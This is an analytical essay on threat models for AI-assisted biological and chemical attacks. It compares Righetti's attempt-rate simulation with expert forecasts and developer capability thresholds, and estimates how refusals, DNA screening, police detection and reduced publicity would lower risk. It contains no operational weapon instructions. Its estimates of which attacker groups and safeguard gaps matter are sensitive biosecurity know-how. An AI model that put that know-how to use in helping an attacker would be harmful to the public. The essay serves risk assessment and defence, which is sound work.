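In Righetti's simulation, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, while the risk rises only sevenfold. The arithmetic gives a similar gap, with 9.4 times as many capable people and 7.9 times the risk. Risk rises more slowly because AI mostly adds people who are less likely to attempt an attack. At the start, biologists are 13 percent of capable people but account for 70 percent of the risk. AI only doubles the number of capable biologists, and 98 percent of the newly capable people come from the other two groups. The average attempt rate among capable people therefore falls from 0.057 to 0.048 per million, even though the rate doubles within each of those two groups.

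This gap depends on Righetti's assumption that biologists are ten times as likely as other graduates to attempt an attack. If every group had the same attempt rate of 0.03 per million, the risk would rise from 0.09 to 0.86 percent, in proportion to the number of capable people. If Amodei is right that experts are less willing than other people to attack, the risk would rise faster than the number of capable people.

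### Three assumptions about intent

If AI has no effect on what people want or attempt, the risk is 0.81 percent, still almost five times as high as before. A threat model can therefore justify concern without predicting any change in motive. It does require a starting attempt rate, however. If the true rate were a tenth of Righetti's, both the original risk and the increase would be a tenth as large.

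If easier access leads more people to try, the result depends on how strongly they respond. Righetti's doubling of attempts gives an annual chance of 1.38 percent. If attempts instead rose in proportion to the chance of success in the laboratory, they would double among biologists, rise elevenfold among graduates and rise tenfold among everyone else. The annual chance would then be about 6 percent, nearly eight times what it would be if intent stayed fixed. There is no evidence that people would respond this strongly, and many who want to kill already have easier weapons. But a doubling is no better supported, and the choice of how much attempts rise affects the result more than most plausible errors in a laboratory trial would.

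The number of people who want to attack may also rise and fall. Righetti cites a study that found jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 during the 2010s, and that about half of the attackers had no connection to a group. Suppose attempts to cause an epidemic are three times as frequent in violent years as in quiet ones, and the two kinds of year are equally common. At today's level of ability, the chance that someone causes an epidemic is 0.09 percent in a quiet year and 0.26 percent in a violent one. With AI's help and the same average attempt rate, those chances rise to 0.4 and 1.2 percent. A violent year therefore adds 0.17 percentage points to the risk today, and would add 0.8 with AI.

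Someone who assessed the risk in a quiet year would underestimate the long-run average by half. This error matters most for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as releasing a model for download. A company can restrict a model that runs on its own computers when threats increase, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

### Forecasts and capability thresholds

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey in which 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about laboratory problems.

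Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' forecasts, taken literally, implied a risk of about 1.5 percent. But the median forecast was still 0.3 percent in a later survey by the same institute, which used a slightly broader definition and a partly different mix of specialists. Either the later respondents gave the test less weight, or forecasts about hypothetical results are a poor guide to what people will believe once those results occur.

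The later survey accompanied the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median risk forecast fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent after respondents learned the trial's results. Respondents then considered a future trial in which 25 percent of beginners succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. This fivefold difference raised the median only to 0.7 percent, a little more than double the original forecast. If half of the beginners succeeded, the median rose to 1.3 percent.

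Righetti's model gives a similar result. If laboratory success among non-biologists rises fivefold and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 0.38 percent, 2.2 times its starting value. The increase is less than fivefold because biologists account for so much of the original risk. However, the agreement may be a coincidence. Parry and colleagues count accidental releases as human-caused, and giving beginners more skill might have little effect on accidents at professional laboratories. If half of the original 0.3 percent came from such accidents and stayed constant, the risk of a deliberate outbreak would have to nearly quadruple, from 0.15 to 0.55 percent. Respondents gave only a total, so it is impossible to tell how much of the increase they attributed to accidents, greater ability or more attempts.

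Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, consider how civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside direct great-power war might contribute to catastrophic terrorism. Their model multiplies attempt rate, success rate and severity. They judge that skills brought home from war zones are unlikely to raise the attempt rate but likely to raise the success rate, and that AI-assisted planning is likely to raise both.

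These judgements give the direction of change but not its size. Kempkey and colleagues also count a larger pool of capable attackers as a higher attempt rate. If AI made an attack feasible for someone who had wanted to carry one out for years, Kempkey and colleagues would record a rise in attempts and Righetti would record a rise in ability, although the person's motive had not changed. Kempkey and colleagues' conclusion that AI may increase attempts is therefore not evidence that AI makes more people want to kill.

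Drone attacks by Mexican cartels show how hard it is to identify where a skill came from. The attacks rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Later reports claimed that people linked to the cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones, but most of the growth came before those reports, and the figures don't show how many of the attackers had trained with the Legion.

AI developers generally set their thresholds by capability alone. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds, for example, depend on how much a model could help someone make a weapon, not on how many people would use it to do so. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, and Righetti quotes part of its definition of that term as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people". He argues that crossing his two thresholds would meet this definition because it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, a loss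 he values at roughly $100 billion.

That argument adds an estimate of intent to a definition that may not need one. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people is severe however unlikely it is, so a threshold based on the size of the harm doesn't depend on how often people attempt attacks. The attempt rate directly affects expected deaths, however. If it were a tenth as high, the increase in expected deaths in Righetti's model would be about 1,200 a year, although the worst case and the AI's capabilities would be the same.

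### Whether to include intent at all

One reason to leave intent out is that nobody can measure it well. Righetti's 90 percent interval for graduates' attempt rate runs from 0.003 to 0.3 per million, a hundredfold range. His interval for their laboratory success spans a fortyfold range, and researchers can narrow it with more trials. A company can test what its model enables volunteers to do, but it has no comparable way to count people who secretly want to cause an epidemic. Governments may have better information from police and intelligence services, but they are unlikely to publish it.

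Intent can also change faster than safeguards can. If a company relaxed its controls because few people seemed interested in biological weapons, one widely reported attack could make that assessment outdated within weeks. A threshold based on capability leaves a margin for such changes in intent.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make a related distinction between states and terrorists, arguing that the threat of sabotage can deter rival superpowers but that governments should limit terrorists' access to AI capabilities. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting AI models from theft and building safeguards into them. The distinction makes sense for attackers who expect to die or remain anonymous, since threats of retaliation have little effect on them. It is less convincing for terrorist groups with supporters and territory to lose.

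Threat models that omit intent go wrong mainly by treating every newly capable person as equally dangerous. In Righetti's figures, AI makes an additional 20,100 biologists and 594,000 people without a relevant degree capable of an attack. At the starting attempt rates, these two increases add almost exactly the same risk. A developer that counted only capable people would consider the second increase about 30 times as serious. The attempt rates are disputed, but ignoring them is also an assumption about intent, because it treats all the rates as equal.

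A threat model that leaves out intent also cannot show whether a safeguard does more good than harm. Refusing to answer questions about viruses makes legitimate research harder, and the benefit depends on how many attacks the refusals prevent. Such a model also omits the part of the risk that arises only when ability and willingness increase together.

These objections matter more for deciding how much to spend on safeguards than for deciding when to investigate. A capability result can reasonably trigger precautions before anyone knows how many people would misuse the model. Deciding which burdensome restrictions to keep requires considering a range of attempt rates, including low ones. A restriction that is worthwhile across most of that range is easier to defend than one that depends on a single guess.

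### Safeguards and the parameters they change

Different safeguards reduce different terms in the model. The table applies four hypothetical improvements to the arithmetic above to illustrate how the safeguards interact with intent. The improvements are not estimates of how well each safeguard would work.

| Safeguard and assumed effect | Parameter | Risk if intent is fixed (0.81% without it) | Risk if attempt rates double for non-biologists (1.38% without it) |
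|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and access limits cancel AI's help in the laboratory | Laboratory success | 0.17% | 0.17–0.23% |
| DNA screening halves success among non-biologists | Operational success | 0.53% | 0.81% |
| Police stop 26% of otherwise successful attackers | Operational success | 0.60% | 1.02% |
| Less publicity keeps attempt rates at their earlier level | Attempt rate | 0.81% | 0.81% |

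Refusals and access limits matter under every assumption about intent, and they matter more if people respond to real opportunities. If would-be attackers learn that AI will not help them, the attempt rate should fall back too, and the risk is 0.17 percent. If they still believe it will help, the attempt rate stays high and the risk is 0.23 percent. But these safeguards work only if attackers cannot use an equally capable model that lacks them.

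In DNA synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check their customers and what they request. Righetti reports that governments had issued guidelines but did not legally require companies to follow them, and that practice varied. He expects biologists to get past such obstacles more often because they can give a more plausible reason for an order. Screening that mainly stops non-biologists therefore reduces risk more once AI has helped them. In the arithmetic, halving non-biologists' operational success reduces today's risk by about 15 percent and the 1.38 percent risk with AI help by about 41 percent.

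The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected capability controls to be very effective in combination. They put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to build an influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if governments also required DNA screening and required companies to keep control of the most advanced models and protect them against attempts to bypass their safeguards. These measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk from AI without changing anyone's motive. The forecast assumes that countries adopt and enforce the rules, which may be harder than designing them.

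### Warning signs

Police can stop someone who has the motive and the means if they reveal a plan. Righetti cites three studies of lone actors. One found that 26 percent disclosed specific intentions about their attack, another that 21 percent shared some details of it, and a third that 76 percent leaked information of some kind. The last figure is much higher because it includes remarks that may reveal a grievance or a general wish for violence without identifying a target or plan.

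A specific disclosure is more useful to police than a vague remark, but only if the listener reports it and someone acts in time. If 26 percent of attackers disclose their plans and police act successfully on half of those disclosures, they prevent 13 percent of attacks. More attackers make vague remarks, but many more people who never attack anyone must make them too, so investigating every remark would produce a great many false alarms.

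The studies may not describe future biological attackers well. They mostly cover people who used guns or bombs, and researchers know about some of these people only because the people themselves talked. Righetti also cites a finding that lone actors were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 for terrorist groups. It is unclear how much of that time they spent on illegal activity, but the difference suggests that lone actors are harder to find.

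AI could make plots harder to detect by shortening the time needed to prepare them. If police have a 5 percent chance of discovering a plot each month, they will discover 46 percent of plots that take a year but only 14 percent of plots that take three months. But a person who asks a company's chatbot for help reveals something to the company that they might never have told a friend. This is a reason to monitor dangerous requests as well as refuse them, although many will come from researchers, writers or people who are merely curious.

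Detection is especially useful during waves of violence, because a measure that stops a fixed share of attackers prevents more attacks when more people try. In the earlier example of waves, a safeguard that halved every attacker's chance of success would reduce the risk by 0.2 percentage points in a quiet year and 0.6 in a violent one. Police can also move staff to meet a sudden threat, but only if they already know what to look for, and DNA screening has to be in place before the wave begins.

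### Publicity

Reducing publicity is the only one of these measures that acts directly on intent. Righetti suggests that heavy coverage of a newly discovered virus could prompt several attempts at once, and compares this to evidence that reports of suicides and mass shootings can inspire imitators. Less publicity makes no difference if intent is fixed, but if AI would otherwise double the attempt rate among non-biologists, preventing that rise cuts the risk from 1.38 to 0.81 percent.

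Governments and companies need to discuss the risk that AI will help people make biological weapons to justify safeguards, but claiming that anyone can now make one might encourage people who had assumed they could not. Exaggerated warnings could therefore lead to more attempts even if people's ability has not changed. Public warnings can avoid some of this by also describing the safeguards and the difficulty of the work.

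### Chemical attacks

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, so a threat model for them has no term for an epidemic. The death toll depends on how many attacks succeed and how many people each one reaches. Matching the 14,000 expected deaths a year in Righetti's scenario would take 140 chemical attacks a year, each killing 100 people. START's CBRN database records an average of about 17 events a year.

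However, more people may be willing to try, because a chemical attack need not endanger the attacker's own supporters. The simplest poisonings take little skill, so for attacks on that scale, changes in motive are likely to matter more than additional help from AI. Skill is still a serious obstacle for a chemical weapon that could kill hundreds, so help from AI could matter much more there.

Substitution also takes away a larger share of a safeguard's benefit when the attack it prevents is smaller. Suppose a chemical attack would kill 20 people, but police or a chatbot's refusal leads the attacker to use a gun and kill 10. The safeguard then saves 10 lives instead of 20. If it stops someone from releasing a virus that would have killed 2.5 million people, a switch to a gun barely reduces the benefit.

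DNA screening does nothing to prevent chemical attacks. The nearest equivalent is to control the ingredients of chemical weapons, partly by having sellers check unusual orders, but many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses. AI models can still refuse to give technical help, though this adds little protection where simple instructions are already easy to find. Warning signs and publicity are relatively more important for simple chemical attacks than for epidemics, because more of the people who want to carry out such an attack already have the means.
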